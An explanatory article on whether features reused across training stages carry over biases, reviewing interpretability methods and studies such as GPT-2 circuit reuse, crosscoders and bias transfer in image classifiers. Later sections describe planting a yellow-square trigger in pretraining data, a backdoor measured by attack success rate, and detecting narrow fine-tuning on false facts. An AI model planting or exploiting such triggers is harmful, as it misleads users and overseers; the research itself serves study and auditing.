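# Do Features Reused for a New Task Keep the Biases of Their First Task? Evidence from Trained Neural Networks

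## What it means for a reused feature to keep an old bias

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its errors and changes the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Developers usually train a network in stages, first on one large task and then on another, starting from the weights the first task produced. This saves a great deal of data and computing time, but a part of the network that formed for the first task may carry that task's systematic errors into the next.

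Suppose a network learns to name animals from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. It may come to rely on grass as a clue to cows. A company then trains the network further to tell cows from horses in drone pictures, and the resulting network mistakes horses in a meadow for cows. It may still be relying on the old clue. But the drone pictures may also have contained more cows than horses on grass, or networks of this design may rely heavily on texture whatever their training. The error looks the same in each case, so we can't identify its cause by inspecting it.

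When a network processes an input, each of its neurons produces a number called its activation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, usually as a direction. For example, if we treat the activations of a layer as the coordinates of a point, a network that represents grass this way places pictures with more grass further along one direction. A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a computation. The components may be neurons or, in language models, attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another.

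*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training. A language model is pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the result is a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained network on a smaller or more specific dataset. *Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It combines fine-tuning on example conversations with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring answers. The *first task* of a feature or circuit is the training objective or data on which it formed. A *new task* is a later or different objective or dataset on which the network uses that feature or circuit, and *recruitment* is this use.

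### The origin comparison

An *inherited bias* is a systematic error or preference on the new task that would be absent, or different, if the recruited part had formed on another first task. Nobody can go back and change the first task of a finished network, but an experimenter can run an *origin comparison* by training several networks on different first tasks, giving them all the same later training, and comparing their behaviour on the new task.

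In an invented example, network A first learns to name animals from photographs in which the background goes with the label, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Network B learns from the same number of photographs of the same animals, but with the backgrounds shuffled so that they carry no information about the label. Both networks then train on the same new pictures, in the same order, for the same number of steps. On test images with unusual backgrounds, A errs 18% of the time and B 6%.

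error(A, then new task) − error(B, then new task) = 18% − 6% = 12 percentage points

The later training cannot explain the gap, because both networks had the same. The first task accounts for the 12 points.

This accounts for A's extra errors only relative to B's history. A third network that began with line drawings on white paper might err 4% of the time, and compared with that network, A's inherited bias would be 14 points. No training history is neutral, so the size of the bias always depends on which network A is compared with. The comparison also doesn't explain the 6% that B still gets wrong, which may come from the new pictures, the design of the network, or images that are hard.

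Even the 12-point gap needs checking. If A also did 12 points worse than B on images with ordinary backgrounds, it would just be a worse network. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same history can differ by chance, and the experimenter has to train several networks with each history. The gap may also depend on how long the later training lasts. If it closes after twice as many steps, the network still had an inherited bias at the earlier point, but a much less worrying one. Researchers have run real experiments of this kind on image networks, both with backgrounds and with backdoors, which are triggers planted in the training data.

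### Three claims and the tools for testing them

An origin comparison credits the first task as a whole. It does not identify the part of the network that carries the bias, and perhaps no reused part does: A's pretraining might have left its weights in a state from which later training makes slow progress. Saying that a *reused feature* keeps an old bias therefore commits one to three claims:

1. The part existed before the new task.
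2. The network uses the part on the new task.
3. This use causes a bias that a different history would not have caused.

For the claim of prior existence, the researcher needs a copy of the network from before the later training. Finding a grass feature in the finished network is not enough, since the new task could have produced it. One common instrument is a *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a picture contains grass. A probe that succeeds on fresh pictures demonstrates that the information is present in an easily readable form. A *sparse autoencoder* requires less guessing in advance about what to look for. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which people then try to interpret. (A crosscoder does this for two models at once, so that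 researchers can sort features into shared and model-specific ones.)

A network may represent grass without using it to tell cows from horses, so researchers intervene on the network to test whether it uses the feature. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, trained an image network on pictures and then on written words, and found that disabling its word-selective units specifically impaired reading. *Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with the one from another input or another model. For example, a researcher might copy the grass activation from a meadow photograph into the network as it processes a horse in a stable, and check whether the answer changes to "cow". *Steering*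 adds a direction to the activations to push the behaviour one way, for instance by adding the "grass" direction to the activations for every picture.

The causal claim requires both an intervention on the feature and a comparison of networks with different origins. To continue the invented example, suppose the researcher ablates the background feature in both finished networks. A's error on unusual backgrounds falls from 18% to 8%, while B's stays at 6%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2, so about 10 of the inherited points depended on that feature. If A's error had stayed at 18%, the first task would still have left a bias, but not through this feature, or not through it alone. A network can also reuse a feature without harm. For example, a grass feature would be useful if the new task were to find good pasture.

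### Other sources of the same error

The most likely rival explanation is that the network learned the bias from the new data. If the drone pictures show mostly cows on grass, a network can learn to rely on grass from them, whatever its first task was. One can test this by holding the first task fixed and balancing the new pictures. The result is harder to interpret when the first task and the new data both contribute to the bias. A network that already has a strong grass feature may use a weak correlation in the new data that a differently pretrained network would ignore. The gap between A and B is then real and counts as inherited under the definition above, even though balancing the new pictures would remove it.

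A network's architecture can also be a source of bias. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which biases it towards certain solutions before it has seen any data. A and B share this bias, so it largely cancels out of an origin comparison. It would also appear in a network trained only on the new task, and changing the design could remove it.

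Ordinary interference is hard to distinguish from a bias kept from the first task, because both involve shared parts. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, so features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. The resulting errors need not resemble the solution to the first task, and they can arise even if the network learned both tasks together.

Sharing can be studied on its own in a very small network. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, used an evolutionary search to build simulated agents with only two neurons between their sensors and motors. The agents had to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines, and also to balance a pole. Agents evolved for one task scored about 98% on it at best, but did little or no better than random agents on the other. The best agent evolved for both scored 95.8% on the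 falling objects and 95.4% on the pole, using the same two neurons for each. Sharing may explain the slightly lower scores, though a more difficult search would produce the same loss. Some populations evolved for both tasks from the start, some for the pole first and some for the falling objects first, and all three schedules gave similar results. This is close to an origin comparison with complete sharing, and it shows no evident effect of history. However, the schedules also differed in how long the agents spent on both tasks together, and similar overall scores could hide different kinds of error.

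### What can happen to a reused part

Later training may leave the old part unchanged and only train the rest of the network to use its output. Engineers sometimes enforce this by freezing the early layers of a network and training only a new final layer. If the frozen layers give similar outputs for inputs that the new task must distinguish, the new layer has to work around that.

Training may instead retune the reused feature, so that it responds to somewhat different inputs. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) retrained image networks to recognise written words, and a small subset of units became specialised for words in the script the networks had learned. Retuning can weaken or remove an old bias, depending on how much the feature changes and on whether training on the new data ever penalises the error the bias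 causes.

A third possibility is that training covers the old part with a small later change, which suppresses or redirects its output on the kinds of input that the training included. The network then behaves well on familiar inputs, but the old bias may return on unfamiliar ones. Finally, training may replace the old part with something new, leaving the old part unused or its weights repurposed. Covering and replacement can produce identical behaviour. A researcher can tell them apart if they can find the later change and remove it, because the old behaviour returns only if the old part is still there and still connected.

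### Exaptation, neural reuse, and b and d

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) objected that biologists used the word "adaptation" both for features that natural selection built for their present role and for features that are merely useful now. They proposed the term *exaptation* for useful features that evolved for another use or for none. In their best-known example, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later served for flight. They treat this as a common scenario and do not insist that it is true. A feather's present use cannot settle the question because, as they put it, "similar results can arise by different historical routes". A fossil of a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds could settle it. For a neural network, a copy saved before training on the new task provides the same kind of evidence.

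The concept of exaptation does not itself cover bias. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson comes closer in *Neural reuse* (2010). He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, from vision to reasoning, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of those domains. He also holds that each region has biases that limit what it can do without extensive rewiring, and he argues for this indirectly. Long connections between neurons use more of the brain's resources, so if any circuit could do any job, a late-evolving ability such as language should use neighbouring circuits. But language used the most widely scattered regions of all the domains he tested, which suggests that something about each local circuit is relatively fixed. Anderson's "bias" is a limit on what a region can easily do, which is different from a systematic error.

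The *neuronal recycling* hypothesis of neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen predicts that reused circuits will cause some errors. As Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014) explain it in *A cultural side effect*, reading is too recent an invention for evolution to have produced circuits for it, so each learner has to take over existing circuits that are similar enough in function and plastic enough to change. For letters, these are object-recognition circuits, which tend to treat an image and its left-right mirror image as the same thing. This helps with recognising a tiger from either side, but it makes *b* and *d* hard to tell apart. On this hypothesis, children confuse the two letters because the reused circuits still have this tendency.

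There is good evidence that the machinery came before reading. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on Brain Functioning and Cognition* (2022) reports the same treatment of mirror images in babies of three to four months, in monkeys and in pigeons. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* (2020), Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues recorded from four monkeys that had never been trained on letters. A linear probe on 510 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual object recognition, distinguished English words from made-up strings with 76% accuracy, compared with 57% for 277 sites in an earlier visual area. Their evidence on mirror confusion is weaker. The probe's outputs were somewhat more alike for letters that roughly mirror each other left to right (a correlation of 0.11) than for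 letters that mirror each other top to bottom (−0.03), and the letter images included no exact mirror pairs.

Rajalingham and colleagues note that a successful probe does not prove that the brain reads words from the signals the probe uses. In the human imaging studies that Kolinsky and Fernandes review, a region that responds strongly to written words in fluent readers also responds to pictures. The region responds to a mirrored picture as if it were a repeat of the original, but it does not do this for mirrored words. So in adults, it has stopped applying the old rule to words.

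Torres, Mota and colleagues (2021) report in *Selective Inhibition of Mirror Invariance for Letters Consolidated by Sleep Doubles Reading Fluency* that first graders read twice as fluently after training that suppressed the mirror rule for letters, followed by sleep. The training intervened on the suspected cause, and the result supports the hypothesis. We can't compare origins, because nobody can find children whose visual system evolved without the mirror rule. The nearest substitute is to compare types of error. The older visual system is sensitive to rotations, such as the one that turns *d* into *p*, so if the hypothesis is right, people should have more trouble with mirror images than with rotations. Adults, literate or not, do find rotations far easier to tell apart.

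Comparing people who can read with people who cannot tests whether learning a new task changes an older skill, because the groups differ in their later training but not in the first task. Kolinsky and Fernandes asked 47 adults to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, regardless of its orientation. With graspable objects such as hammers, illiterate adults took an average of 826 milliseconds for both identical and mirrored pictures. Adults who had learned to read as children took 591 milliseconds for identical pictures and 625 for mirrored ones. The new task altered the old skill, which is the reverse of an inherited bias and suggests that learning to read changes the circuits it recruits.

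It is still unclear whether learning to read retunes the old features or leaves their rule of treating mirror images as the same intact and adds a learned suppression on top. Researchers have argued for both. In *Letters away from the looking glass*, beginning readers still processed mirrored letters according to the old rule, but by the sixth grade they no longer did, which fits either explanation. *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* (2025) provides slight support for the view that something of the old rule survives. Dyslexic students recognised a word equally quickly whether they had first glimpsed it intact or with one letter mirrored, but only when that letter's mirror image was not another letter.

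## How reuse is measured, and what shared parts do not prove

Neuroscientists have to infer what happened to the mirror rule from reaction times and brain scans, but researchers who study artificial networks can save a copy of the network at every stage of training, switch off any component, and move activations from one network to another. They measure reuse mainly by comparing the circuits that one network uses for two tasks, patching activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version, or describing both versions with one dictionary of features. Researchers have found shared parts with all three methods. But a shared part may be harmless, and sometimes the measurement makes parts look shared when they aren't, or hides real sharing.

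### Overlap between two circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *indirect object identification*, the model reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom gave a basket to" and should continue with "Anna". In the *coloured objects* task, it reads a text such as "There is a green pen, a red cup and a black ball. What color is the cup?" and should answer "red". Each colour prompt began with a similar question and its answer, so that the model would reply with a colour. The two tasks have no subject matter in common, but both require the model to choose one of several earlier words and repeat it.

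Merullo and colleagues located the circuits with *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. Activation patching on one attention head changes the input of every later component, so a researcher can't separate the head's direct effect from its indirect ones. Path patching keeps the later heads at their original values, except those whose response the researcher wants to see. Merullo and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the model's answer, then for heads that affect those, working backwards through the network.

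In the example with Anna and Tom, early heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* then send a signal that turns the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. *Mover heads* copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Anna", and a *negative mover head* lowers the score of "Tom". In the colour task, the early heads detect that "cup" occurs twice. *Content gatherer heads* carry information about the question to the end of the text, and the mover heads use it to find and copy the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

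The two circuits have 25 heads in common. Another four, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, matter only for the names, and three content gatherers matter only for the colours. That makes 32 heads in all:

overlap = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 78%

GPT-2 Medium always prefers the right name, but it gets only 49.6% of the colours right. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. They forced these three heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

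The negative mover's share of the gain is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are more informative because, after the change, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The link between the two groups of heads therefore works for colours as well as names. The repair doesn't show that GPT-2 could have solved the task by itself, because the experimenters had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress.

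The result has a more basic limitation as evidence for an inherited bias. GPT-2 learned both abilities in a single training run on a large body of text, so neither task came first. The shared heads may have formed to handle names, colours or, perhaps most plausibly, copying in general.

One of the shared mover heads causes a systematic error. It attends too strongly to the word "brown", and to a lesser extent "orange", and promotes these words when another colour is correct. We would need a GPT-2 trained on different text to find out where the error comes from. The same head also copies names, and Brown is a common surname, but this is weak evidence that the error comes from copying names, because Orange is not a common surname.

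### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that a component shared by two tasks may be one that the model needs for everything. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and ARC (a set of multiple-choice science questions), in five models of two to four billion parameters. The components were attention heads and *MLP blocks*, the layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an automated method scored every component's importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

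Li and Subramani ablated these circuits and calculated what they call a specificity gap:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on that task when another task's circuit is removed

If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit does. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another.

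They then repeated the analysis with individual neurons in place of whole components. The gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the circuits became much less consistent from one prompt to the next. With whole components, the task's circuit covered a median of 89% or 78% of the circuit for a single prompt, depending on the scoring method, compared with about 4% with neurons. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features in one model gave results close to those for neurons. Finer units therefore help distinguish tasks that whole components barely separate, but the resulting circuits change with the prompt.

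Li and Subramani measure overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit, the same calculation that gave 78% for GPT-2. With one of their two scoring methods, the component-level circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of a tenth of the components. But when they used both methods to find the circuit of the same task, the two results overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

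This weakens the case for a shared algorithm behind the 78%, but I don't think it removes it.

 

MLP blocks account for most of the sharing that Li and Subramani found. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits have 17 components in common, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the prompt. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found counts only attention heads. They also checked two less similar tasks. When the model had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one, 4 of the 18 components in the circuit also belonged to the colour circuit. When it had to name capital cities, 4 of the 16 components also belonged to both the name and colour circuits. So not all pairs of tasks in GPT-2 Medium share most of their circuit components. However, the four shared components in the capitals circuit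 were all mover heads, out of seven in that circuit, which suggests that the model uses the same copying heads widely.

Counting shared heads can also make two tasks look less alike than they are. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for names with the ten for colours, they found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the heads that XL used for names acted as mover heads in the colour task. A larger network has more heads that can do the same job, and it need not use the same ones each time. Shared neurons are harder to dismiss as general-purpose parts, because neuron-level circuits rarely overlap. One example is the addition neurons that language models also use for sums over months.

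### One task, several circuits

Both kinds of comparison assume that a task has a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by writing 32 variants of four tasks. In the indirect object task, for example, they added a third person to the story or replaced the names with single letters. They located a circuit for each variant and measured its *faithfulness* on the other variants. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left intact, so a score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

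The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit remained faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. These totals mostly reflect one task, *entity binding*, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In that task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. All nine pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences transferred both ways, compared with 3 of 21 from a task about indirect objects. The failures can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

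Rai and colleagues also mixed arithmetic and entity binding in one dataset and searched it for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, as good as or better than the circuits they had found for each task alone. But those separate circuits hardly worked on each other's tasks, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. (A score below zero means the circuit did worse than a model with everything ablated.) Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15% came only from the arithmetic circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. The search had joined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the high faithfulness scores.

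This is a particular problem for research on inherited bias, because a bias often affects only unusual inputs. If one prompt in fifty triggers an old shortcut, the components that produce it contribute little to an average over all fifty, so a circuit that explains the task well may leave them out.

### Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version

When researchers compare a model before and after further training, they know which version came first. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for *entity tracking*, a task similar to Rai and colleagues' box task. Their prompts list seven boxes and the object in each, then ask about one box. They compared Meta's base model Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was trained on conversations with users, and Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic.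 Goat's training adjusted only a small set of added weights, while FLoat's adjusted all the model's weights. Both Goat and FLoat became much better at tracking boxes, even though their arithmetic training contained none.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. It works in four steps:

1. *Structure reader* heads collect information around the earlier mention of the box.
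2. *Position detector* heads, active at the box's label in the question, work out where in the list the right object stands.
3. *Position transmitter* heads carry that position to the end of the text.
4. *Value fetcher* heads attend to the object at that position and copy it.

They patched in activations from a second prompt with different boxes and objects, and found that the middle groups of heads carry a position. When the right object came third in the second prompt, the patched model tended to name the third object from the first prompt. If the heads had carried the name of the box or the object, the patch would have changed the answer differently.

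Prakash and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still relied on the circuit by keeping the same 72 heads in each model and replacing the output of every other head with that head's average output. The last column gives the circuit's accuracy as a share of the full model's.

| Model | Further training | Full model | 72 heads alone | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
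| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | arithmetic, added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less. In Goat and FLoat, the original circuit alone did better than the whole base model, but it did not account for all of their improvement. A new search in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones, so arithmetic training had kept the original heads in use and added others.

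Prakash and colleagues then ran Goat and the base model on the same prompt and copied the output of Goat's value fetcher heads into the base model, whose accuracy rose to Goat's level. Copying the same heads' output from FLoat had the same effect. So most of the improvement affects the answer through these heads, the last step in the process, and the three models still represent the information in compatible ways.

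These results are strong evidence that a circuit existed before the later training and that the later models use it. They are weaker evidence of recruitment for a new task, because the base model could already track entities, and Prakash and colleagues did not test whether Goat uses the same heads for arithmetic. They showed that an existing circuit survived and improved while the model learned something else.

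The study doesn't test for inherited bias. It doesn't trace any systematic error to the circuit, and all four models share the same pretraining, so it can't compare the effects of different pretraining. In their ethics statement, Prakash and colleagues suggest that unbiased base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing new biases. Their experiments don't measure this, and the circuit's growth from 72 heads to 175 adds many components where new faults could arise.

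The way the circuit works does suggest where to look for a bias. It finds objects by their position in the list, and no objects in these prompts move between boxes. A researcher could fine-tune the model on stories in which objects do move, then check whether it still names the object that was originally in the box. If it does, and a model that learned a different tracking method in pretraining does not make this mistake after the same fine-tuning, the error would be an inherited bias.

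### When the circuit moves

A circuit found in the base model may not accurately describe the model after fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. At each step they measured how strongly each connection affected the answer, and added up the absolute changes since the start. The circuits shifted substantially in all five tasks, including a pronoun task in which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Attention components shifted more than MLP blocks.

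Chen and colleagues then tested the common practice of locating the circuit for a task and training only those components, in the hope of leaving other abilities alone. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but training the same number of randomly chosen components worked about as well. The benefit therefore came from training fewer components, not from knowing which ones mattered. Results improved when they first fine-tuned the model normally, located the circuit in the finished model, then started over and trained only those components.

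They suspect that the practice has looked successful elsewhere because researchers usually test it on factual knowledge, which depends more on the slower-moving MLP blocks. Their own evidence for this is weak. When they made a model forget facts about biology, the located components scored 0.736 and the random ones 0.716. For a skill that depends on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results appear to conflict with the stable circuit in Llama-7B. Chen and colleagues' total also grows when the same components do the same job more strongly, which is part of what Prakash and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also trained their models directly on the tasks whose circuits they followed. Both studies found that some of the important components after training were not in the original circuit.

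A researcher who finds a biased circuit in a base model therefore has to locate it again in the finished model. If removing the original components from the finished model does not remove the bias, other components may have taken over the same computation, so the bias could still come from the first task.

### Comparing dictionaries of features

Circuit methods need a task to start from. A crosscoder, the two-model version of a sparse autoencoder, does not. With a base model and the chat assistant made from it, for example, it works as follows:

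1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations at the same layer and position.
2. An encoder reads the two sets of activations together and calculates one number, f, for each entry in a large dictionary. This number expresses how active the entry is, and for most entries it is zero.
3. Every entry has two directions, one for each model, called its *decoder* vectors. The crosscoder multiplies both by f and adds up the results for all active entries, to reconstruct the activations of each model.
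4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders to make both reconstructions accurate while using few entries at a time.

After training, the researcher compares the lengths, or *norms*, of the two decoder vectors:

chat share = length of chat decoder / (length of base decoder + length of chat decoder)

If the share is close to 0.5, the feature contributes about equally to both models. If it is near 1, the feature contributes almost only to the chat model, so chat training appears to have created it. If it is near 0, chat training appears to have removed the feature.

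The trouble comes from the pressure to use few entries. The usual way to apply it is a penalty on each active entry, in proportion to f times the sum of its two decoder lengths. This penalty can create a "new" feature out of an old one. Take a feature that contributes 5 units to the chat model's activations and 2 units to the base model's. Its true chat share is 5/7, or 0.71. If training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 4 per unit of contribution, then the best contribution u to reconstruct a true contribution a is the one that minimises

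(a − u)² + 4u

which gives u = a − 2, or zero if a is less than 2. The chat contribution shrinks from 5 to 3 and the base contribution from 2 to 0. The measured chat share is now 3/3 = 1, and the crosscoder presents a feature that the base model already had as an invention of chat training.

The penalty also does not discourage splitting a shared feature in two. It is exactly the same for one entry with two decoders as for two entries that are active on the same texts, one for the base model only and one for the chat model only. If the crosscoder learns the split version, the researcher sees one feature disappear and an apparently new one take its place.

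*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a crosscoder that uses BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active entries. For each batch of text, it ranks the activations of all entries, weighted by the sum of their decoder lengths, and keeps only the largest. The entries it keeps are not penalized for their length, so in the example above the base contribution can stay at 2. The limit also discourages splitting a feature, because the two halves count as two entries.

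A researcher can also check a suspicious entry directly by finding the scaling of its chat direction that best explains the base model's activations. In the example, the best scaling would be 2/5, or 0.4. For a feature truly absent from the base model, it would be close to zero.

These errors all make old features look new, so a bias that came from pretraining would seem to come from chat training. A crosscoder can also only sort features, so researchers still have to steer or ablate a shared feature to find out whether the model uses it. They have done this with persona features, which represent the kind of character a model is playing.

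### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sometimes subtracting one model's activations from the other's reveals a difference without any dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary, unrelated texts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five positions, and averaged the differences.

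These averages reflected the training material. When Minder and colleagues used a standard technique to translate them into words, between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to that material. They also added the difference back into the fine-tuned model at greater strength. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking facts began to write about cakes.

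With this information and five test prompts, an AI agent based on GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its error a little by representing "baking" whatever it is reading. They tested this by replacing the activations along the difference direction with those of the original model. As they expected, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of the three models also became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but its activations had changed so much in training that replacing activations along other directions did similar harm.

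If the explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, some of the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the weaker trace may reflect weaker learning. Broad chat training left little or no such trace.

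The trace comes from the most recent task, so it is not yet an inherited bias. The experiments included models that had chat training followed by narrow fine-tuning, and in these the narrow material dominated the combined difference. The experiments did not include the reverse order, which would have shown whether the trace survives later training.

The finding affects the design of origin comparisons. Experimenters like narrow first tasks because they are easy to run and control, but these tasks may leave an unusually strong trace that broad pretraining would not. Such experiments may therefore overstate how much bias survives in models trained in the usual way. One way to test this is to mix unrelated text into the first task's training data.

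### What each method can establish

The table sets the three kinds of measurement against the three claims behind an inherited bias.

| Method | The part existed before the new task | The new task uses the part | This use causes a bias that another history would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits | Only with a search in an earlier copy of the model | Yes, if removing the part harms this task more than removing other tasks' circuits does | No |
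| Patching between base and fine-tuned model | Yes | Yes, for the ability that the researcher tests | No, because both models have the same first task |
| Comparison of dictionaries | Yes, if checks rule out false sorting | Only with steering or ablation | No, unless the two models have different first tasks |

To support the last claim, a researcher could apply these methods to the two models in an origin comparison. The most direct test would be to patch between them. If copying the reused part's output from model B into model A removes A's extra errors, then that part carries the bias. Patching worked between Llama-7B and Goat because one descends from the other and they represent information in compatible ways. Models that started from different random weights generally don't, so a failed patch between them would be little evidence that the part doesn't carry the bias. The researcher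 could give both models the same starting weights, although their representations may still drift apart. A crosscoder can handle incompatible representations because it learns a separate direction for each model, but the researcher would then need to ablate a feature in each model to connect it to the errors.

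## Image classifiers that keep the shortcuts of their pretraining

Image classifiers provide the cleanest comparisons between networks with different pretraining because they take little compute to pretrain. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, trained a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, in about an hour on one graphics chip. This is fast enough for an experimenter to pretrain the same network twice with one deliberate difference.

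The main experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used convolutional networks. They showed that a bias from pretraining can survive and identified some of the conditions under which it does. We can't infer from them how much bias survives in today's vision-language models, which are far larger and learn from pictures and text together.

### A planted shortcut

Salman and colleagues pretrained one copy of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They pretrained another copy on the same photographs after adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs, without changing any labels, so that the square became a clue that a photograph showed a dog. They then trained both copies on other image collections, none of which contained the square.

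To measure the bias, they took test images that a network classified correctly, added the square, and counted how many it now got wrong:

attack success rate = images that become wrong when the square is added / images that were right without it

The square may cause some errors by covering part of a picture, and the copy with ordinary pretraining shows how many. The inherited bias is the difference between the two copies' error rates.

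When Salman and colleagues froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new final layer, the square misled the copy pretrained with the planted shortcut more than it misled the other copy. This happened on every dataset they tried. When they trained the whole network, the bias still transferred, but less strongly.

The frozen networks support all three claims needed to show that a bias was inherited. The frozen layers existed before the new task, and the final layer has to use them because it has no other input. Comparing the two copies ties the extra errors to the squares in pretraining. This evidence applies to the frozen layers as a whole, since Salman and colleagues did not search them for the feature that responds to squares.

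Planting the square in more of the dog photographs made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on how sensitive the network was after training on the new task. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong bias in a pretrained network will remain strong after fine-tuning, or that a weak one will be harmless.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to new training images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This worked when they trained the whole network, but some of the bias remained when they kept layers frozen.

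Most of these results come from ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other network designs, the bias again transferred through frozen layers, but when they trained the whole network, every other design was more robust than ResNet-18. This is one reason not to assume that the effect is the same size in current models.

### Shortcuts from ordinary photographs

Real training data rarely contain planted squares, so Salman and colleagues repeated the comparison with biases that occur in photographs. In one experiment, a network learned to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The network was then trained further on 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, none of which included people. It was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether the further training updated only the final layer or every layer.

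Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The first task was to classify 10,000 faces as old or young. The biased network trained on a set in which men made up 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces but only 1,000 of the 5,000 young ones. The control network trained on a set in which men and women were equally common in both groups. Both networks then trained on another 10,000 faces, in one of three mixes: only women, 80% women, or half women and half men. Gender carried no information about age in any of these mixes. Yet in all three, the biased network remained more sensitive to gender than the control, even when every layer was free to change.

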